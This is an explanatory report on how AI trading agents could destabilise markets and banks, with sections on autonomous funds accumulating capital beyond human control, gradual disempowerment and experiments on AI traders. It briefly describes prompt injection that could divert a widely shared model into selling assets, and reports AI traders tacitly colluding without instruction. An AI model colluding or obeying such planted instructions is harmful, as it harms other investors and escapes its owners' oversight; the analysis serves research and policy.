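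### Faster decisions in thinner markets

Adrian was concerned that AI makes it quicker to write the code for a strategy and test it on past prices, so firms can bring a strategy to market, or drop it, much sooner than before. An AI agent does not obviously speed up the trading itself, because computers already trade far faster than people. An agent built on a large language model can take seconds to make a decision that a conventional trading program makes in a tiny fraction of a second.

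In a crisis, fast changes of strategy give everyone else less time to respond. When a human committee needs two days to approve a sale, buyers have two days to raise money. If AI agents at many funds revise their strategies within the same hour, the selling may be over before the buyers' own committees have met.

High-speed trading may also spread to markets that are poorly equipped for it. Computer models already account for much of the trading in shares, currencies and the most heavily traded government bonds. Exchanges in some of these markets have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. Exchanges and brokers also use kill switches, which cancel a single trader's orders and block new ones. Adrian warned that such tools may work less well in private markets and in markets where dealers trade directly with one another, because these have no central place to halt trading.

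In these markets each sale also moves the price further. Suppose each $1 billion sold lowers the price of some thinly traded bonds by 0.5%, five times as much as in the earlier example. Then k reaches 1 when funds with leverage of 5 together hold only $50 billion of assets. A group of autonomous funds too small to disrupt the market for large companies' shares could therefore cause a fire sale in such bonds.

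### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies briefly traded almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. The steepest part of the fall took minutes, and prices recovered most of it within half an hour. That September the two federal regulators of American markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the fall.

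Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager wanted protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading added to the volume, which made the program sell even faster. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew, until orders to buy E-minis totalled about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

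At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By then, many firms that normally made markets in individual shares had withdrawn. Over the next few minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments before. Some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

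Accounts of the crash differ on how much the selling program mattered. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors examined the trading records for E-minis on that day and the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms did not start the crash, but they would not have held enough contracts to stop it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the imbalance that day. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year.

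The crash shows how programs that each behave as designed can produce a result nobody wanted. The selling program did what its user had set it to do, unlike the faulty software that nearly ruined the broker Knight Capital in 2012. The crash also suggests that a very short pause can help, at least on a central exchange where one control stops all trading in a product.

The episode can support either side of the argument about AI agents, though. The selling program followed a crude rule, and an agent with any grasp of its owner's interests might have stopped selling when the price collapsed. But it might equally have taken the collapse as a reason to sell faster. Prices also recovered before the end of the afternoon, so the episode provides little evidence on whether automated trading can cause the long crises that damage the wider economy.

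### Faster withdrawals from banks

AI agents could also destabilise banks by moving cash. A bank lends out much of its customers' money for years, so it cannot repay them all at once. It can usually rely on most of them to leave their money where it is, partly because moving it is a nuisance. An agent told to find the safest account or the best interest rate can move the money at any hour, and thousands of agents may respond to the same rumour.

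CNA reported Barr's warning that even legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards. Banks might also be unable to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent's request, so a bank under pressure would have to choose between delaying withdrawals and risking a payment to a thief. The Bank of England's committee warned that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

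Bank runs can be fast without AI. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, withdrew more than $40 billion in a day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. A household whose savings are fully insured has much less reason to rush to withdraw them, and so does an AI agent acting for it, although the agent may still move the money to get a better rate. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which slows withdrawals for now.

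A bank run can hurt funds that have no money in the bank. To pay its depositors, the bank may sell bonds, which lowers the value of the same bonds held by others. It may also cut its lending to hedge funds, which then have to sell assets. Agents that only manage savings accounts can therefore set off a fire sale.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many financial firms rent their AI models and the computers that run them from the same few companies. The *Financial Stability Review* (2026) of the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that relying heavily on a few outside providers adds to operational risk. About a fifth of significant incidents at banks between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 began with outside providers, according to ECB data in Portfolio.hu's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of technology, and the report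 does not attribute those incidents to AI.

AI agents that depend on the same cloud data centre may all stop trading if it fails, whereas the danger of a shared model is that they may all make the same trade. An outage can prevent a leveraged fund from reducing its risk and keep potential buyers out of the market, although it does not force a fund to sell. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank of England cited recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to depend on one provider of critical software.

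A shared model is also a more attractive target for attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its task. An attacker who finds a way to make a widely used model sell assets could try it on every fund that uses the model. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the potential gain can grow with the number of agents, while the cost of finding the flaw stays the same.

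Changing suppliers only partly solves the problem. A fund can keep a second model in reserve, but if every fund chooses the same reserve, they will all move to it during the same outage. Large providers also employ more security experts than a small fund could afford, so a fund that runs its own model to avoid depending on a provider may be easier to attack.

### Whether varied agents could steady prices

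AI could also make investors' strategies more varied. Hiring analysts to develop an original strategy costs more than most small investors can afford, but an agent can research one cheaply. Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts could in principle each follow a different strategy, and some would buy when others sell. In the fire-sale model, these agents would be the missing buyers. They could also trade at all hours and would not panic as people do, so they might buy underpriced assets within minutes. Adrian accepted that faster decisions may make markets more efficient in normal times, and said policymakers should not try to slow innovation.

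Agents that trade differently in normal times may still trade alike under stress. An agent may have an original reason for buying a share, but if its mandate limits losses to 10% in a month, it will sell after a 10% fall like any other fund with that limit. Lenders also push funds to sell together when they demand more collateral from all of them at once. If the agents' plans come from the same model, they may fail in the same conditions even if they differ in detail.

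Even an agent with good judgement also needs cash, because it cannot buy more than its fund can pay for. In the earlier example, funds with $200 billion of assets and leverage of 5 turn a 2% fall into one of 10%, by the simple formula. Suppose other funds, which do not borrow, hold $5 billion in cash between them and spend $1 billion for every 1% that the price falls. Their cash runs out once the price is down 5%, and the total fall is 7.5% rather than 10%, a considerable reduction for such a small sum.

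Breeden raised the possibility of building public objectives into trading agents, so that they would give some weight to market stability as well as to their owners' profit. Owners would have little reason to choose such agents voluntarily. In August 2007, a fund that kept its positions until Friday while its rivals sold would have recovered much of its loss, but a fund with too much debt could not have waited that long.

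## The view that capital could grow beyond any person's control

People who hold the third view of autonomous funds worry that a successful fund could keep almost everything it earns and grow until it holds a large part of the world's wealth, with no person deciding how the money is used. This could happen over decades, whereas a fire sale is usually over within weeks.

There is no public evidence that anyone has built such a fund. The argument that one could be built comes from economic theory and historical comparison, and critics have disputed nearly every step.

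### What normally stops a fortune from growing

Rich people spend money on things they enjoy, give some away and leave the rest to be divided among their heirs. If a fortune is split between two children every 25 years, it has to grow by about 2.8% a year after spending and taxes to leave each child as rich as the parent was. Rich families also face social pressure, since neighbours and politicians may turn against a family that hoards a vast fortune.

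A fund does not die, has no personal expenses and has no children to inherit its money. If an AI agent's mandate is to make the fund as large as possible, the agent can reinvest nearly everything the fund earns. The fund will then grow faster than most personal fortunes, even if its rate of return is no higher.

The fund's size would matter more if AI changed how workers and owners divide income. Today most income goes to workers as wages, and the rest to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. If AI does more of the work, more of the income goes to capital, and directing capital brings more power. Voting a fund's shares helps to choose the directors of companies, and deciding where it invests influences which factories and laboratories those companies build.

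The last step in the argument is to suppose that no person controls the fund. Other people can persuade or shame the owner of a great fortune, and they can expect someone else to take over one day. None of this applies to an AI agent if nobody has the authority to change its goal. Governments could still tax the fund or seize its assets, so the argument also assumes that they notice the fund too late or that it has become too influential for them to act.

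### How long it would take

Suppose that, after payouts, a fund's wealth F grows d a year faster than all other wealth W. The ratio between them then grows exponentially:

F/W = (F₀/W₀)e^(dt)

Here t is the number of years, and F₀ and W₀ are the starting amounts. A $100 billion fund in a world with $500 trillion of wealth, a round figure used for illustration, starts with $1 for every $4,999 owned by others. To hold a tenth of all wealth, it needs $1 for every $9 owned by others, so the ratio must rise about 555-fold. The time in years is the natural logarithm of 555, about 6.32, divided by d.

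| Lead over other wealth (d) | Years to reach a tenth of all wealth | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 632 | 852 |
| 3% | 211 | 284 |
| 5% | 126 | 170 |
| 20% | 32 | 43 |

With a 5% lead, the fund takes 126 years to reach a tenth but only 44 more to reach half. Starting size matters less than one might expect. With the same lead, a $1 billion fund would reach a tenth only 92 years later than a $100 billion fund.

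A fund's lead depends on what it spends as well as what it earns. If every investor earns 6% a year and other owners spend half of that, a fund that spends nothing grows 3 percentage points a year faster than they do, without any special skill. The actual lead would be smaller because other people also add savings from their wages. It is doubtful that any fund could keep a lead of 5 points for a century, let alone 20 points for three decades, because a strategy that works with $100 billion may fail with $50 trillion.

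### Three outcomes that people often confuse

Warnings about AI and wealth can refer to futures that differ in who owns the capital, who decides how to invest it and who benefits.

| Outcome | Who owns the capital | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people grow much richer | Those few people | Their AI agents, on their orders | Those few people |
| A few AI systems direct many people's savings | Many people | A few AI systems | Many people, while the systems serve them |
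| Capital serves nobody | Nobody, or people who own it in name only | AI systems | Nobody |

The rich could pull ahead simply because they can afford better agents. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets in which AI agents deal with one another, such agents could exploit regulatory loopholes faster than anyone else could respond. Preliminary studies also suggest that more capable agents negotiate better terms. This would increase inequality, but people would still control the money.

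Control can also become concentrated while ownership stays widespread. If 100 million people each have $10,000 in funds that run on the same AI model, together they own $1 trillion and keep the profits. But one model invests the whole sum and perhaps votes the shares. The firms in the British survey already rely heavily on three AI model suppliers, although few of the firms let AI place trades.

Capital could have a legal owner and still serve nobody. For example, a foundation set up to cure one disease might instruct an AI agent to grow its endowment. If the disease disappears and nobody has the power to change the instructions, the agent may go on accumulating money for no purpose.

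A tax on large fortunes could limit the inequality in the first row of the table but would do little for savers who all depend on one model. Much of the published debate is about which of these futures is likely.

### If machines could do all the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that inequality could become extreme. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital has tended to lower the return on it and raise wages. Workers can use only so many hammers, for example, so each extra hammer is worth less, while the workers become more valuable.

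They expect advanced AI and robots to end this correction, because machines that need no workers stay useful no matter how many there are. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. The wealthiest 1% of Americans already own 54% of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. Large investors can also buy into private companies that most people cannot. These companies now account for 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

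Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who save most among the people already rich when full automation arrived. They expect differences in investing skill to fade, since anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. Patience and taking the right amount of risk would matter more. They expect wealth to flow to investors who come close to the Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing long-run growth in wealth.

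For a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays out double the stake, the Kelly rule is to stake 20% of one's money each time. Over a long series, the money then grows by about 2% per bet. Someone who stakes half their money each time has a higher average gain per bet, but over a long series will almost certainly lose money, at about 3% per bet.

An autonomous fund could suit these conditions well. Trammell and Patel suggest that an AI may be much easier than a person to commit to a fixed policy, and they expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and foundations that spend slowly. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year. That would cancel a lead of 5%, but it would hardly matter with the much higher returns that Trammell and Patel expect in a fully automated economy.

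Their essay is mostly about human owners and their heirs, so it supports the first outcome in the table. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital to keep wealth from concentrating without limit. Countries would have to coordinate this tax because capital can move abroad.

### How much of income would go to capital

In reply, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that AI may raise capital's share of income, but he doubts that the share would approach 100%. Whether the share gets that high depends partly on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Most estimates from past data are below 1.

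In the simplest standard model, capital's share of income divided by labour's share is proportional to

k^((σ − 1)/σ)

where k is capital per worker and σ is the elasticity. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the capital per worker cuts capital's share to 20%. With an elasticity of 2, it raises the share to 41%. Even then, capital per worker would have to grow about 39,000-fold for the share to reach 99%.

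Albrecht rejects the premise that capital would keep growing that far. People invest only if the return covers the wear on their machines plus a reward for waiting of perhaps 3–5% a year, by Albrecht's estimate. Fast progress in AI makes last year's equipment obsolete, so investors need a higher return to make up for its lost value. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, a chip would have to earn its owner some 33–35% a year to justify buying more.

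Restrepo (2025) reaches the more extreme result that labour's share of income falls towards zero, in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work. Workers in this model still earn wages, which settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, but total output grows far beyond those wages.

The argument about autonomous funds does not depend on capital's share of income reaching 100%. If that share were 35%, a fund with a tenth of the world's capital and average returns would receive 3.5% of all income. If the share rose to 70% and then stopped, as Albrecht thinks possible, the fund would receive 7%.

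### Owners who never have enough

In a 2026 podcast conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel argued that a few relentless savers can transform an economy, because their wealth grows faster than everyone else's and their preferences come to determine what the economy produces. Trammell replied that such people have always existed, but that heirs later squandered their fortunes or foundations spent them.

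Imas rejected the premise that owners want to accumulate wealth without end. People tire of having more, and rich industrialists have often used their fortunes to win admiration, for example by building libraries. If most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, the return on capital would also fall, and the rich would have less reason to save. Imas accepted that the argument would be right about anyone who valued accumulation for its own sake, but said that people seldom do.

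This objection is stronger against a dynasty than against an autonomous fund, because an agent whose only goal is to make a fund larger has no reason to spend money on things like libraries. Imas's point about falling returns still applies, because even a fund that never spends its gains needs profitable investments.

### Whether people would remain the owners

Trammell and Patel assume that people will continue to own most capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that assumption, as well as the assumption that governments and AI systems would respect property rights indefinitely. If the law let AI systems own property, he expects they would end up with all the capital, because the systems instructed to seek the best returns would get them. If the law did not, he expects they would find it hard to do business.

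In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a blogger who writes as Beren compares future human owners of capital with the European landed aristocracy. Beren points out that aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost their dominance within two centuries. Their wealth was in land, while the highest returns came from factories and railways. Diversifying across established businesses would not have preserved their dominance, because much of the growth came from new ones. Investors also could not predict which ventures would succeed, so they could not capture all the gains.

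Readers of the post disputed the comparison. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, although another replied that most of the old landowning class has vanished. A third rejected the premise that AI managers would have interests of their own, arguing that aristocrats need not have lost ground if the share of industrialists working only to enrich them had matched their share of capital. The dispute is therefore about the principal–agent problem, specifically whether owners can build agents that stay loyal to them.

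Trammell also thinks ordinary investors can still keep up. Private companies make up less than 20% of the value of American companies, excluding very small ones, so anyone who buys a broad stock market fund owns a share of most of the rest. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, considers this kind of economics too cautious. In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, a post from February 2026, Kulveit argues that economists change a few numbers in their models and assume that society's structure stays much the same.

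### Gradual disempowerment

A year earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had described a broader danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize it. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because neither can function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60% of national income. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less money to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

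Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over investment decisions, among others, to AI. A firm whose staff check every decision would be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and investors would move their money to the rival. This could happen even if no manager wanted it, because managers who insist on approving each trade may lose clients until only those who don't insist remain.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably and may own a good deal, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Richer companies could also use their money to influence politics, which would make either process harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow disempowerment but say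 that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson rejects the premise that AI systems would come to own the capital. He argues that people own it now and would still receive income from it after wages disappeared. Competition gives owners a reason to stop supervising their AI systems, but not to give those systems their money. Davidson gives the example of a person who lets AI systems earn as much as they can without any oversight, which is in effect an autonomous fund with a human owner.

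Davidson thinks extreme concentration of wealth among a few people is the more likely result. In self-described rough notes, Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a short essay, argues that giving each person a faithful AI adviser would help only a little, because states and corporations also pursue goals. A saver's agent may represent that saver perfectly while the company that runs the fund has a far more powerful agent working for its own interests.

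In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) rejects a different premise, that society would drift towards disaster without organised resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could limit it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore produce political conflict long before AI could take control.

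Such resistance is more likely if people can see the problem. A fund that starts with 0.02% of the world's wealth and grows 5% a year faster than the rest would hold only about 0.05% after 20 years, which might not alarm anyone. Once it held several per cent it would be hard to miss, but it might already have bought political allies. Davidson is more hopeful, and argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond.

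### Economies of AI agents

Other researchers study what happens when AI agents do business mainly with each other. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own identities and crypto wallets, independent of any human operator, so that they could own assets and make binding agreements. Courts might not recognise this ownership. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents produced, exchanged and sometimes lent support without explicit economic instructions. However, the experimenters had given the agents scarce resources and a need for energy to keep operating, so the results show how agents respond to such pressure, not that they seek wealth unprompted.

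The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) why some limits on company growth may not apply to AI. A large human company becomes hard to run because people can share only so much information and some of them avoid work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to remove any incentive to avoid work. A fund run by thousands of agents might therefore keep growing past the size at which a human firm would become unmanageable.

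Hadfield and Koh also describe a theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which capital eventually produces nothing for people. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. A few faulty ones tend to produce more than one copy of themselves, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the rest. Eventually the faulty machines take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on the faults being hard to detect.

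An autonomous fund could resemble a faulty machine if its agent reinvested money that the owners wanted to spend. But owners can detect this more easily than the buyers in the model, because they would notice that a payout hadn't reached their bank accounts. The comparison works better for a fund without living owners, or one whose mandate forbids payouts for many decades.

To accumulate capital for a century, a fund would also need to keep the same goal. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) that challenges the premise that language models have stable preferences. The fund would also have to replace its AI model many times. Each replacement gives someone a chance to change the goal, and even if nobody does, the new model may interpret the same mandate differently.

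## Do AI traders copy one another, collude or panic?

Whether autonomous funds would all sell at once in a crisis depends on how AI agents respond to one another. Few real markets contain enough AI agents to test this, so economists have put them into artificial markets, where every trader is a program and the economists know what each asset is worth. They have looked for herding; for panics, in which investors rush to get out because they expect others to do the same; and for tacit collusion, in which traders keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement or communication.

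Most of these experiments use either reinforcement learners or language models. A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the market, tries different actions and keeps a running score of how much each one earns in each situation. As training goes on, it experiments less and mostly repeats whatever has scored best. A language model takes a written description of the market and produces a reply one word at a time, using patterns from its training text. Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a trading decision.

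Most agents that retail customers connect to their brokerage accounts are language models. Reinforcement learning is already common in algorithmic trading, and economists usually study it using Q-learning, one of its simplest forms.

### A run on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, compared the two kinds of AI in the same game. Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund, and 20 of them never sell. The other 30 choose at the same moment whether to redeem their share for $1 or stay until the fund's investment pays out. If everyone stays, each share pays $2θ, where θ is a number up to 1 that measures how well the investment is doing. But the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and raising $1 uses up $1.25 of assets. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

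2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody redeems but only about $0.79 if all 29 others redeem. Staying beats redeeming only if fewer than 20 of the others redeem. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best no matter what the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is best. Between those values, economic theory allows two outcomes, one in which everyone stays and one in which everyone redeems.

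The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds, and the economists repeated the training 25 times. When the payout was certain, the learners all redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. An investor who expected each of the others to decide by coin toss would choose the same cut-off.

The economists then made the payout risky without changing its average. The investment paid $2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. Most Q-learners redeemed when θ was below roughly 0.85, although staying was the better choice from 0.77 upwards. In a version where the fund could run out of cash before paying everyone, they redeemed when θ was below about 0.95.

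Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's observation that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will also avoid a cold one. After each round, a Q-learner replaces the score of the action it took with 90% of the old score plus 10% of what it just earned. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, the correct score for staying is 1.6. A default pays nothing, so it multiplies the score by 0.9. Five defaults in a row reduce the score to 0.94, which is less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The chance of default in all of any five given rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but such a streak is bound to happen over a long training run. From then on the learner redeems, and its low score for staying is almost never corrected. Its exit also reduces what the others earn by staying, which lowers their scores too.

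Learners that gave less weight to each new result took longer to panic. They also redeemed less when a failed investment paid 75 cents instead of nothing. Constant experimentation would correct the error, but the economists consider it unrealistic because experiments cost money.

The economists used 30 separate copies of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the language-model investors. The risk of default made almost no difference to these investors, because they compared average payouts. All the copies redeemed when θ was low and stayed when it was high. In the middle range their decisions differed, even though they had identical instructions and the economists had set the model's randomness to its minimum. Some copies predicted that the rest would stay, while others planned for the worst case. The fund avoided a full run, but its managers would have struggled to predict how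 many investors would leave.

### A run on a bank

Language models were less steady in a longer game. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 AI depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank. The bank paid withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. Each withdrawal weakened it, but it could have survived if the depositors had stayed. The depositors could not communicate, and they saw the bank's finances one round late. Fu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of seven leading models, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%).

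In a second game, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose investments would pay out later. The borrower defaulted in 83% of runs, nearly always before its first investment matured. In a third game, backers pledged money to a new project, which failed in only 23% of runs. Waiting did little harm in that game, because backers got their pledges back if the project never launched.

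Fu and colleagues then let the participants make promises that the software enforced. In one arrangement, the bank offered depositors a payment for promising to stay, due only if the bank survived. In another, it asked them to promise without payment, and they could cancel with one round's notice. Depositors could also form a coalition whose members promised to stay and could see one another's positions. The borrower and the project's founder had similar options. The table shows the share of runs that ended in failure.

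| Arrangement | Bank | Loans | New project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid promises | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid promises | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Paying for promises helped the bank and the borrower least. The payments added to their debts, so they made few offers. Promises seemed to work best when made early. When participants committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed no more than 10%. This is only a correlation, and a model that tends to trust others may both promise early and stay.

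The same model could prevent a collapse in one game and cause one in another. Without any promises, DeepSeek always saved the bank when it played the depositors, but always brought down the borrower when it played the lenders. Testing it only on the bank game would have badly misled a supervisor about how it behaves as a lender.

The 77% is not a forecast for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that failure was possible but avoidable, and outcomes near such a tipping point are unusually sensitive to what depositors do. Their method may also exaggerate withdrawals. Each depositor states a probability of withdrawing, and the software uses it to determine randomly whether the depositor withdraws. A depositor that states 20% every round would presumably stay if it had to choose, but it has a 93% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds.

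### Whether language models follow the crowd

A human benchmark for research on herding is an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009. In it, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Everyone could also see the earlier trades, and in the main versions each purchase raised the price and each sale lowered it.

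Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four language models the same trading task as human professionals. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models followed their own signal in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signal and traded on other traders' actions in at most 9% of decisions, against about 20% for the professionals. When they did so, they tended to trade against the crowd.

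However, following one's own signal does not always make the most money. In one version of the game, the price moves slowly because the market maker who sets it thinks most traders probably know nothing. It starts at 50, and two purchases in a row raise it only to about 58. Any trader who receives a signal knows that the two buyers almost certainly had signals too. Under the game's rules, the asset is then worth about 69 on average, even if the trader's own signal is bad. That trader should buy, but a model that follows its signal would sell for 58.

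Hansen and Lee therefore repeated the experiment, this time telling the models when following others would be profitable. The models then followed others more often, though still not readily. So a fund that tunes its agent for profit might remove some of the independence that the models showed at first.

The models also behaved less logically than the headline figures suggest. The signals were colours, and when red stood for good news and green for bad, the models correctly followed very few of them, presumably because their training text usually uses the colours the other way round.

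The experiment also did not test what happens when many funds act on the same news. Each trader had a separate signal, so following it made the trades more varied.

### Bubbles

A market can also become unstable if traders expect recent price changes to continue. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that AI traders have this expectation. The study tested fourteen models in simulated markets, mostly made up of 20 copies of a single model. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest a round, and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7. Since 14 units of cash also earned 0.7, a share was worth 14 throughout the 20 rounds.

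Bubbles formed even though the rules gave the traders enough information to work out what a share was worth. The models based their price forecasts heavily on recent returns and acted on these forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. In their reasoning during bubbles, they wrote that they were buying because the price was rising and hoped to profit before it fell. Like many people, they sold shares that had risen too readily and held on to those that had fallen.

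The bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui told the models to avoid particular biases and grew when the instructions encouraged those biases. These results are better evidence of what caused the bubbles than the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

Ouyang and Sui adapted their design from the experiment in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), where AI traders kept prices close to the true value. The difference in results more likely comes from the choice of models or the wording of the instructions than from the information the traders had. Hansen and Lee note that the traders in the 2025 experiment could calculate the value directly because they had full information about dividends and interest rates, but Ouyang and Sui's traders had much the same information.

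Traders in Ouyang and Sui's market could not borrow or sell short (bet on a fall). Bubbles in a real market might be smaller because sceptics can bet against them, or larger because optimists can borrow.

### Collusion without communication

Traders with private information have a reason to limit how much they trade. For example, two such traders might know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy might raise the price by $1. In this simplified example, both pay the final price.

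| What the two traders do | Shares bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 each | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $12,500 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

Both traders earn more when they both hold back, but each could earn even more by buying more while the other holds back. Other investors lose when both hold back, because the price rises by only $5 instead of $6.67 and so stays further from the share's true value.

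The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji gave Q-learning programs a more complex version of this problem in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The programs traded repeatedly in a market that also contained uninformed traders. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but the economists found that they earned more than they would have by competing, and that they did so in two different ways.

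Some programs learned to punish each other for buying too much. A program cannot see its rival's orders, but it can see the price, which moves further than usual when the rival buys too much. Each program trades cautiously while the price stays in its usual range and aggressively for a while after an unusual move. In the example, a trader that cheats by buying too much gains $1,563 once. If both traders then compete, the cheat earns $1,389 less per round than it would by holding back, so two rounds of punishment make cheating unprofitable.

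Punishment fails when traders can tell too little from the price about what a rival did. Cheating in the example moves the price by only $1.25, which erratic trading by uninformed investors can easily hide. Punishment also fails in markets where prices already reflect information efficiently, because informed traders there conceal their orders among everyone else's, which makes cheating hard to detect.

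The other route, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity", requires no strategy. A large order loses a lot of money if uninformed traders happen to push the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, a Q-learner gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score stays too low even though large orders pay well on average. A lucky gain has no lasting effect, because the learner keeps placing the order until its score falls to the right level. The programs all end up placing small orders, and their profits rise as if they had agreed to do so.

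This can happen in the noisy or efficient markets where punishment fails. It weakens when noise is low, or when the programs give less weight to each new result, so that bad luck averages out. It also depends on rivals making the same mistake. A trader who learned what large orders were really worth could place them and take much of the profit, as the cheat does in the example.

Anand and colleagues see a resemblance to the panic in their own experiment, where bad luck also put Q-learners off a profitable action. Whether this weakness in learning enriches traders or harms them depends on the pay-offs in the market. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of their work, describes collusion as "win-win" for the traders involved and the run on the fund as "lose-lose".

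Language models can collude too. *Ex Machina* cites an experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues in which language models that set prices for competing sellers learned to keep prices high. The experiment involved goods rather than shares, and sellers of goods can usually see exactly what their rivals charge, which makes it easier to punish a rival for undercutting them.

### Why the experiments disagree

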